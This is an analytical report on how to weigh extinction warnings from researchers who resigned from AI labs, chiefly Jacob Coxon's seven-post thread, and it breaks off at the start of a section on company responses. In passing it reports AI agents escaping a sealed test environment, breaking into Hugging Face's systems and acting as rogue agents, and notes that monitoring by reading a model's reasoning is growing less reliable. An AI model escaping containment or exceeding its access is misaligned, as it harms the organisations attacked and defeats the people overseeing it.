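# How to assess extinction warnings from researchers who resign from AI companies

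## Who has resigned and warned, 2023 to 2026

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a series of researchers have left these labs and told the public, as they left or soon afterwards, that the work is dangerous. In this report, "resignation warning" means a statement of this kind. The warning that reached the most people came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, in seven posts on X, of gambling with everyone's lives.

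### Some terms, and why worried people work at the labs

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses *misalignment* to mean AI systems behaving in unintended ways. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that thinks about as well as a person. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

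*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Many people at the labs expect to get there this way. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes the worry that progress will accelerate until people can no longer monitor the technology, and rogue models become possible. But he expects human bottlenecks to slow the loop a good deal. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though writers dispute the exact wording.

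Many of the people at AI companies who fear what they are building joined because of that fear. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) draws on Coxon's posts to describe the reasoning at Anthropic, which is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. Individuals reason similarly about their own work. Joe Carlsmith, a safety-minded researcher who had worked for years at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a long essay on his reasons when he took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model, Claude.

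Someone who joined a lab because AI frightened them has usually held that fear for years by the time they resign. Their resignation therefore often reflects a changed opinion of the company rather than a new fear of AI.

### The departures in order

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023. He left to speak freely about risk, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had thought general AI was decades away but no longer believed that. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

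The next departures came from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, resigned in May. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left in October on what looked like good terms, saying he could publish more freely outside. In January 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had also left, had called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" in a public post.

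Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter saying that "the world is in peril". He gave no clear reason for leaving, and Tech Brew (2026) noted that the crises he had in mind went beyond AI and that he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay about advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that a company holding users' most private confessions would face growing pressure to exploit them.

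Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left on 9 June for similar reasons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes months of trying to keep Google from selling its AI to the American military without limits on lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

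In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment, more than 1,100 current employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published on 11 September, Benton (2026) wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any living person. He said that Coxon's resignation on 8 September had prompted him to speak sooner than he had planned.

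Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post included in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he says that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, came next with an essay in the *Atlantic* on 3 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, and that he wanted a safety culture closer to that of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

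Very few of these people warned of extinction when they left. Coxon and Benton did, and so did Hinton if he meant "catastrophe" in his usual sense. Adler and Kokotajlo wrote about the stakes for humanity without specifying an outcome. Leike and Robinson criticised how a company was run. Hitzig objected to advertising, and Kalinowski and Turner objected to military use and surveillance. It is unclear what Sharma was warning about.

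Press lists do a poor job of separating departures by reason. In February, a CNN article put Sharma and Hitzig in a single wave of departures and also covered two xAI co-founders who had given no reason for leaving and an OpenAI safety executive whom the company had fired. Many departures have nothing to do with alarm. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) recorded that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. A reporter who writes that "another researcher has quit over AI risk" should check whether risk was a reason for the departure and, if so, which risk.

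### Why Coxon's post travelled so far

Coxon's post drew far more views than Leike's or Sharma's. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Sharma's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon's had more than 115 million the day after he wrote it. It had 169 million by 13 September, when the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times Leike's audience.

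The figure for Sharma needs correcting. Particle's *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, citing Forbes, reports that his letter had about a million views by the afternoon of the day he posted it. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives a later count of more than 7 million. By that count, Sharma drew more views than Leike, and Coxon's lead over Sharma falls from about 170-fold to about 24-fold, which is still huge. But views count displays of a post, and one person can account for several, so Lichtenberg's remark about "over 100 million accounts" overstates what anyone measured.

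Paddo attributes this to the replies. Earlier leavers had met silence from their old employers, whereas senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, and one of them gave a probability. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Nolan was already reporting two such endorsements on the morning of 9 September. But it is doubtful that most people who saw the post also read the replies.

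Lichtenberg offers a political explanation. Data centres had become unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. There was no such backlash when Hinton quit and gave his warning in 2023. The explanation would be stronger if people opposed data centres because they feared extinction, but their complaints are mostly about bills and land.

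Lambert puts more weight on the summer's events. AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI had produced startling results in mathematics, so people outside the industry were already wondering whether to care. Fear is also the easiest story to pass on. Coxon had help from the media too. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread went up. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination and considers it normal practice. Such planning can explain a good first hour, but it can hardly explain 169 million views.

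Lichtenberg and paddo both assume that Coxon said what earlier leavers had said, which looks doubtful. Leike's best-known line is about a company's priorities, and Sharma's letter was cryptic, whereas Coxon told readers that they might die and roughly when. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of this plainer message from that of the summer's incidents, but both seem likely to have mattered more than the press plan or the data centres.

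Two other ideas are relevant to whether the size of a warning's audience should affect how we assess it. Lichtenberg uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it, whatever the evidence for it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. paddo uses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's idea of a *preference cascade*, in which people who already held a view privately begin to voice it once they see others do so.

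Each new voice in a preference cascade adds some information, because the speaker formed the opinion beforehand, whereas the hundred-millionth view of a post in an availability cascade adds none. Something like a preference cascade probably happened among lab staff, many of whom had signed the July letter weeks before Coxon posted, and something like an availability cascade among the public. An assessor can therefore ignore the view count and still consider which insiders spoke up.

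### Leaving, objecting and staying

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for the choice these researchers faced. Members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. An objection has more force when backed by a credible threat to leave, but if those who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman also saw a particular difficulty when an organisation produces something that harms people whether or not they belong to it. Members cannot escape the harm by leaving, so they may convince themselves that they must stay to prevent the worst, and become more convinced of this as things deteriorate.

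Turner tried to influence Google from within before he resigned. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to him. He also wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, but guesses that Dean did not. Turner left only after Google signed. Some colleagues stay in order to steer the company, but he doubts they can, because their influence did not win even one binding provision on a question he considers clear.

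When Coxon resigned, he asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A month later, on 8 October, Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that a given country or company must win the race because the others would be worse.

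Bengio's letter is also partly a recruitment notice for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that LawZero lacks time "and people like you". This is worth knowing, but it is no reason to dismiss his argument.

He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Benton reports that his former colleagues gave another reason, which is that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. A third reason matters more to outsiders than to staff: current employees can confirm or correct what a departing colleague says. Coxon's colleagues could back him up with some authority because they still worked at Anthropic. If every worried researcher took Bengio's advice, the next person to resign would have fewer people inside who could do this.

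OpenAI's history gives some support to each side. When Leike left, the Superalignment team he had led dissolved, as Gizmodo recounts, so the company lost both an internal critic and the team. But a threat to resign can change a frontier lab's decisions if enough employees join it. In November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit, and Altman came back. Those employees wanted him to return, and nobody has yet organized a comparable threat on behalf of safety. A safety researcher who resigns alone has much less power, at least inside the company, and any influence the resignation has comes from the public.

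Benton took a course between the two. He left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, because he believed the public would not support restraint while it could not see what happens inside the labs.

### The people who say nothing

There seems to be no overall count of the people who stay at the labs despite serious worries, or who leave without saying why publicly. The nearest thing is Kokotajlo's estimate, given to Fortune (2024), that about 16 of the some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described people "individually giving up", though he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Only a few of those who left explained why in public. At about the same time, Platformer judged in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there remained highly sought after.

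There are better numbers for those who stay and object. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the user akrolsmir (2026) copied the July letter's public signatory list on 28 July. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nolan put the total above 1,300 by September. On the July list, 267 people, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names, which suggests that counting public resignations would miss a good deal of concern.

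People can want slower progress for many reasons, so the 1,134 signatures should not be read as forecasts of extinction. Lambert, who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, thinks a substantial group of lab employees holds views like Coxon's but is unsure whether it is a majority. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because employees may keep quiet when they are content, bound by a contract, or hoping to do more good that way. The people who resign and warn are a small, self-selected group, so an outsider can infer little from their number about what their colleagues think.

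Two days after Coxon's thread, the *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) objected that he had not answered the essential question of what anyone was supposed to do. He had mentioned a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities as one costly step that might be necessary, but he did not set out a plan. Lambert complained that people mean very different things by "existential risk". A legislator's aide reading Coxon's seven posts faces both problems, and it is unclear whether anyone can assess a warning that defines neither the danger nor what to do about it.

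## Separating the claims inside a warning

A resignation warning usually contains several claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another. A researcher might write in a single post that her company skipped a safety test and that AI will kill everyone. An email could prove the first claim but not the second. An assessor should therefore separate the claims before judging any of them. Most of what departing researchers write falls into five kinds: reports of what a company did, reports of what its staff believe, technical judgments about the present state of alignment, forecasts, and recommendations.

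### What would settle each kind of claim

Records such as test logs, contracts, emails and launch dates can settle a claim about what a company did, but the company holds most of them. Employees who were present can testify, and outsiders can sometimes investigate. For example, METR, the organisation Benton joined, published a 91-page report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Laws can also require companies to report incidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports such laws because AI companies understand their technology and its risks far better than governments do, and may be reluctant to volunteer bad news.

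Some sentences that read like reports of a company's conduct are judgments of it. "The company is irresponsible" combines something the company did with a standard for judging it, and two people can agree on the facts but disagree about the standard. The assessor should ask what the company did before asking whether it acted responsibly.

The best evidence for a report of what staff believe is what they say under their own names and what they do when acting on the belief requires a sacrifice. A few colleagues can show that a belief exists at a company, but showing that it is common takes a survey, or at least many signatures on a statement of that belief. Many people signed the July letter, but it was about pacing AI development, and signers were not asked about extinction.

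SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported another test, suggested by Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher. He wrote that if Anthropic seriously believes in the risk, the risk had better appear in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. We would not learn much from a mention of extinction, because lawyers fill these filings with remote dangers to protect the company from lawsuits. We would learn more from its omission, though the filing gives the company's official position, which may differ from what its researchers think.

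Technical judgments concern what anyone currently knows how to do. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made one after the Hugging Face attack, writing in Fortune (2026) that the world's best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". Alignment researchers and independent evaluators can assess such a judgment even if they don't work at the lab in question. It is hard to prove that nobody has a working method, but one working method would disprove the claim, so the obvious step is to ask the company for its method and let outsiders try to break it. That works for today's agents, but nobody can test a method on a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so judgments about aligning one will depend on argument for longer.

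A forecast can't be settled before its date arrives, and sometimes not even afterwards. If someone says that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030, humanity's survival past that date doesn't prove them wrong, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check. In the meantime, an assessor can examine the argument, the forecaster's record and any nearer-term predictions that the forecast implies. Lab employees may have seen unreleased models, which is a real advantage over outsiders, but they too can only predict what will happen.

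Recommendations are neither true nor false, but engineers, lawyers and economists can estimate whether a measure would work and what it would cost. The public and its legislators should decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and a researcher who has just resigned has no more authority on that question than anyone else.

### Coxon's thread, post by post

Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, printed all seven of Coxon's posts in order, and CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the same wording. The table sorts the contents of the posts.

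| Post | What Coxon claims | Kind of claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He did pretraining research at both companies. Neither is "acting responsibly", and both are "racing" to self-improving superintelligence. | Company conduct, plus a verdict on it | Employment records; research plans and safety decisions, from the companies, their staff or investigators |
| 2 | Progress "is not slowing". Systems will soon "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". | Public fact, then forecast | Published tests of current models; for the forecast, the next few years |
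| 3 | The people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and some admit more fear in private than in the press. No other human activity is as dangerous. | Staff belief, then a comparison of risks | Named colleagues, anonymous surveys; for the comparison, estimates of AI risk and of rival dangers |
| 4 | Many at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes. People at Anthropic have, but think they must get there first. | Staff belief | Staff at each company; each company's published reasoning |
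| 5 | Entering the "endgame" is a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. Rushing alignment needs extraordinary confidence. | Recommendation, resting on a technical judgment | The state of alignment research; public debate about who should decide |
| 6 | The Hugging Face attack made pacing agreements between US labs "more viable". Preventing a global race may take "a temporary ban" on improving models. | Forecast about politics, then recommendation | What labs and governments agree to; analysis of whether anyone could enforce a ban |
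| 7 | Researchers should consider calling for "different conditions" before someone trains a superintelligence without understanding "its mind". | Recommendation, resting on a technical judgment | Research into what happens inside models; the researchers' own consciences |

Coxon's best-known sentence, in post three, reports what other people believe, but many readers took it as his own forecast. Forlini's *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), presents it that way in both the headline and the text. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) goes further. It describes an estimate by Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI, of around 50% for human extinction, then says Coxon quit with "a similar prediction", although Coxon's thread gives no probability. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’*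 (2026), for the Associated Press, is more accurate. It still presents the claim as one about what people believe, although it changes "the people building AI" to "some" of them and killing us all to a threat to human life.

In fairness to the headline writers, Coxon plainly shares the fear, since he wrote about gambling with our lives. The distinction still matters for checking the warning, because a colleague can confirm that people at Anthropic expect a disaster but not that one will happen.

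"The people building AI" is also a loose phrase that could mean everyone at the labs, most of them or a worried minority. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concludes that "everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real", but one resignation and a reply are weak evidence for a claim about everyone. Coxon's remark about private fear is narrower and in one way better, because he says he heard it himself. If he named the people he heard, they could confirm or deny it.

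The comparison at the end of post three has drawn more criticism. Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* cites a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal, and continuing greenhouse gas emissions, as rivals for the most dangerous human activity. The objection is reasonable, because ranking AI above nuclear war requires at least a rough probability for each, and Coxon gives neither. But it undermines only that one sentence, not the report about staff.

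Coxon's claim in post two that progress is not slowing is the easiest for an outsider to check. SiliconANGLE reports that on the day he posted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The week before, Anthropic had used Claude to turn an important proof into a form that computers can verify, which took 11 days instead of the expected years. These results support Coxon on the pace of progress in mathematics, but they are much weaker support for his forecast that AI systems will acquire power and resources, which depends on what the systems try to do and on who stops them.

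The technical judgments are easy to miss because Coxon doesn't state them separately. In post seven, Coxon asks researchers whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding it for success. Coxon is assuming that researchers lack this understanding today and that somebody might start the run anyway. An expert could examine either assumption, and both would be more useful to a legislator as plain statements.

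### Sharma's letter and Robinson's essay

Sharma's letter, printed in full in Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026), offers much less to check. He attributes the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons. He thinks humanity may be nearing a threshold at which its wisdom must grow as fast as its power, but this forecast is too loose for any observation to count against it. He comes closest to reporting company conduct when he writes that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gives no example, and he says in the same sentence that he has seen similar failings in himself and in society at large, so it is barely an accusation. He makes no recommendations, and his own plans are poetry, group facilitation and what he calls "courageous speech".

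The statements in the letter that are easiest to check are about work that went well. Sharma says he developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, saw them put into use, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Landymore, writing for *Futurism*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer ran the headline *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, and critics applied the word "vaguepost" to Coxon seven months later.

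Yet Sharma had published specifics the week before. Hawley describes a study Sharma co-wrote of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It found that Claude endorsed some users' stories of persecution and wrote personal messages that users then appeared to send word for word. The study seems close to the last project Sharma mentions in his letter, on how AI assistants could "make us less human". A reporter would have learned more about his worries about AI from the paper than from his resignation.

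Robinson's essay in the *Atlantic* is nearly the reverse. He describes how OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge, a practice he took part in during his three and a half years there. This is a report of company conduct, and the company hardly disputes it. OpenAI calls the practice "iterative deployment", and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that the company responded to Robinson by saying it continues to improve its safety measures.

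The disagreement is over the method's consequences. Robinson argues that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which is a technical judgment about safety engineering. The claim is not quite true by definition, since a company could in principle find and fix every serious problem in testing before anyone outside was affected. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which makes it harder to argue for relying on testing to catch the failures.

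Robinson also says the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. A regulator with good records could check this by comparing incidents over time. The News International reports that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models, and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. The cancelled model suggests OpenAI does sometimes act before a failure reaches the public, though the notifications look more like evidence for Robinson.

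Robinson's forecast is a scenario in which autonomous agents behave like tireless ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. He recommends that labs adopt the kind of backup systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster at a nuclear plant or an airport, and that they develop a new science of controlling autonomous agents. He does not think new regulations alone will be enough. His verdict that "culture is broken", which Simon's NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), put in its headline, is probably the least useful line for an assessor.

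### Can anyone act on Coxon's warning?

Forlini complains that Coxon gave the public and regulators nothing to act on. Coxon named no project that a company could shut down and no leader who should step down, and he proposed no new legislation. He showed no emails or screenshots in which executives saw the technology slipping out of their control and ignored it. He also didn't describe how Anthropic researches new models and suggest a better way. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the result would be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no non-public information about the practices that concerned him.

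Lorenz's argument is serious. Regulators act on specific things, such as a product, an incident or a broken rule. If a warning frightens a hundred million people without identifying any of these, they will support whichever proposal is already available. The day after the thread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That seems to fit Lorenz's argument, although paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting the bill.

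The thread contradicts parts of the complaint. Coxon did propose a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and he spoke well of pacing agreements between American labs. The ban was specific enough for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take a different position. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he had just published an essay in which, as paddo points out, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

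The demand that Coxon name a project to shut down is also harder to meet than it sounds. His main fear is of AI that improves itself, and SiliconANGLE noted at the time that no lab had announced a working version, so he may have had no such project to name. The demand for documents makes sense for only some of his claims. If he says that his colleagues are afraid, and colleagues confirm it under their own names, a screenshot adds very little. Krietzberg is right that Coxon exposed no specific wrongdoing, but what senior people say in private about the danger of their own product is surely non-public information.

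The critics are right about post one. The thread depends on its accusation that neither company "is acting responsibly," but Coxon does not support it with a single decision by either company. The only concrete event he cites is the Hugging Face attack, which was already public and involved OpenAI's models. He gives a motive for Anthropic, the company he was leaving, but describes no conduct. Departing researchers may have good reasons for rarely producing documents, but he could have described the type of decision that alarmed him without producing any.

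The proposed ban also lacks detail. Coxon says it "may" be necessary, but he doesn't specify who would impose it, how long it would last or what would count as improving a model's capabilities. A legislator's aide could use this to start a conversation but not to draft a clause. Coxon could have largely answered Forlini by naming a threshold instead of a project, such as a share of AI research done by AI beyond which a lab should stop.

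Forlini is milder than her headline. She gives Coxon credit for giving up his Anthropic shares, and thinks a warning with little detail may make it easier for others to speak because they need not feel they have the burden of proof. That might well be true, but it does not help anyone assess Coxon's warning.

### Two common errors

People often treat a confirmed report of belief as if it confirmed the forecast. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, he confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, but he did not show that it could. Sanders told his followers that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". By using the word "admit", he presents the researchers' belief as something they know. Paddo calls Hubinger's own estimate "a belief, not a measurement", but is less careful elsewhere,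 where he writes that since the chief executive agreed with Coxon, the disagreement was never about the facts. That doesn't follow, because the two could agree about the forecast and both be wrong.

When the people who know a technology best are frightened of it, that is still some evidence of danger, and outsiders should be more worried than they would be otherwise. But researchers at one company read the same papers and talk to each other, and many joined because they already held this view, so the tenth colleague to agree adds much less evidence than the first.

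The opposite error is to reject a factual report because the forecast beside it seems absurd. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to an "AI psychosis factory". Even if he is right about extinction, Coxon's report that his colleagues fear it could still be accurate. That would be alarming in a different way, because some of the world's most powerful companies would then employ people who sincerely believe their product might kill everyone and who keep building it. The News International makes a smaller version of the same mistake by mentioning Coxon only for his supposed prediction and remarking that such predictions are impossible to test. Most of the thread is about other things, several of which are testable.

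A bad forecast is some reason to discount the same person's technical judgments, because both depend on how well that person understands AI. It is much less reason to doubt their account of what colleagues said or how a company runs its launches. Even a reader who thinks all talk of extinction is nonsense has reason to ask whether Robinson is right that OpenAI's failures are getting bigger.

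## Confirming what a warning says about a company

### Two accusations from 2024

Two researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 made accusations specific enough to check. Leike's was about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never got the promised share and that the company had turned down its requests. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but he did not mention the 20%.

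Logs of who used which chips would largely settle this, but OpenAI holds them. Even with the logs, the company could still argue that ten months is too soon to say it broke a four-year promise. The accusation still looks well supported. The head of the team made the general complaint under his own name, and several people gave a reporter the specifics, though they may all have been describing the same few refusals.

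Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. He said Microsoft had not waited for approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Microsoft denied this and said the Indian tests had used none of OpenAI's models. It later reportedly acknowledged that the tests had included an early version of GPT-4.

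An admission by the accused company is about the best evidence an outsider can get, since Microsoft had every reason to stick to its denial. The episode also suggests that a reporter shouldn't drop a story when a spokesperson denies it, because the spokesperson may not know what a team on another continent ran two years earlier.

Leike and Kokotajlo each gave reporters specific details to investigate. Leike cited a share of computing power, and Kokotajlo named a country and a skipped approval. Coxon's thread gave them no such details, so they mostly checked his warning by asking whether his colleagues agreed with him.

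### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Most of the evidence came from three statements by senior people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply from Hubinger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety research team at Anthropic, posted five points and said he was writing in a personal capacity. The third statement is *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). The table compares these statements with Coxon's main claims.

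| Coxon's claim | Hubinger (Anthropic) | Marks (Anthropic) | Pachocki (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Confirms it | Confirms it, and adds that senior staff are generally more worried | Does not mention extinction, but wants humans to keep control of the future |
| The labs are racing to self-improving superintelligence | Does not address it | Says developers believe they are in a race, and cites commercial incentives too | Says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement in order to stay at the frontier |
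| Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence | Says Anthropic has no plan yet and is not clearly on track for one | Says current methods can "nudge" AIs but not robustly align them | Says no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Believes Anthropic "is trying its best" | Does not address it | Calls for extreme caution and for slowdowns, without accusing OpenAI |

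The first claim got the most support. Hubinger, repeating Coxon's adverb, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, could come "in the next few years". His remark about seniority also fits Coxon's report that executives express more fear in private than in the press, although Marks did not say anyone was hiding anything.

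However, Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and their "we" and "AI developers" are as vague as Coxon's "the people building AI". Their posts show that some senior safety staff at Anthropic hold this belief, but they are weaker evidence of what employees in other roles believe, such as those who sell Claude to banks.

The second claim comes closest in the thread to an ordinary fact about company conduct, and OpenAI had published most of the evidence for it before Coxon posted. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of three company priorities. He also writes that greatly accelerating this kind of research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively. A reporter who wants to confirm that OpenAI is trying to build self-improving AI can cite Pachocki instead of Coxon. The description "racing straight" is more debatable,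 because Pachocki also says the company will hold back further scaling when it needs to.

Coxon doesn't say what the plan for alignment would be, if there is one, but Marks does. Researchers would make AIs good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Pachocki describes a related difficulty. He says OpenAI's own evaluations show that it can rely less and less on its main method of checking its models, which is reading their written reasoning. These are admissions against interest from people with access to the models, so they deserve more weight than Coxon's brief assertions on the subject.

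None of the three supported the accusation that opens the thread, and Hubinger comes close to rejecting it for Anthropic. But someone could try their best at a project that no responsible person would have begun, and that may be roughly what Coxon thinks. The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. So for Anthropic, the accusation amounts to a claim that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Readers can agree or disagree with that claim, but no internal document would prove it.

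Coxon's claim that many at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes also went unconfirmed. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, is a counterexample. He writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". But he is one of thousands of employees, and only a survey could show whether Coxon is right.

### Corrections to the list of supporters

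Reports of who backed Coxon contain several mistakes, all of which make the support look slightly stronger than it was. For example, paddo lists Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" among the replies to Coxon, but the call comes from an essay dated 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the same order of events. Pachocki did not endorse Coxon, but his essay is in one respect better evidence for Coxon's warning than a reply would have been, because Coxon's thread did not exist yet and could not have influenced him.

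Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". This is the widest endorsement anyone gave, but also the least informative, because it does not say which parts are accurate. Both Lichtenberg and paddo describe Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but he had left at the end of August. Paddo also credits Marks with the phrase "broadly accurate", but Marks's post called the thread "very worth reading", which someone could say even if they disagreed with half of it.

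Support extended beyond these names. The news outlet Zeteo collected statements by nine researchers, including Coxon. Six still worked at a frontier lab: three at Anthropic, two at OpenAI (Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams) and one at Google DeepMind. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. They agreed with a recommendation, but that doesn't establish whether they would also call their employer irresponsible.

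Nolan accurately described how much had been confirmed on the first morning, when she wrote that two current employees had confirmed "some of" Coxon's assertions. A reporter can do the same and name each assertion that was confirmed.

### What the companies said

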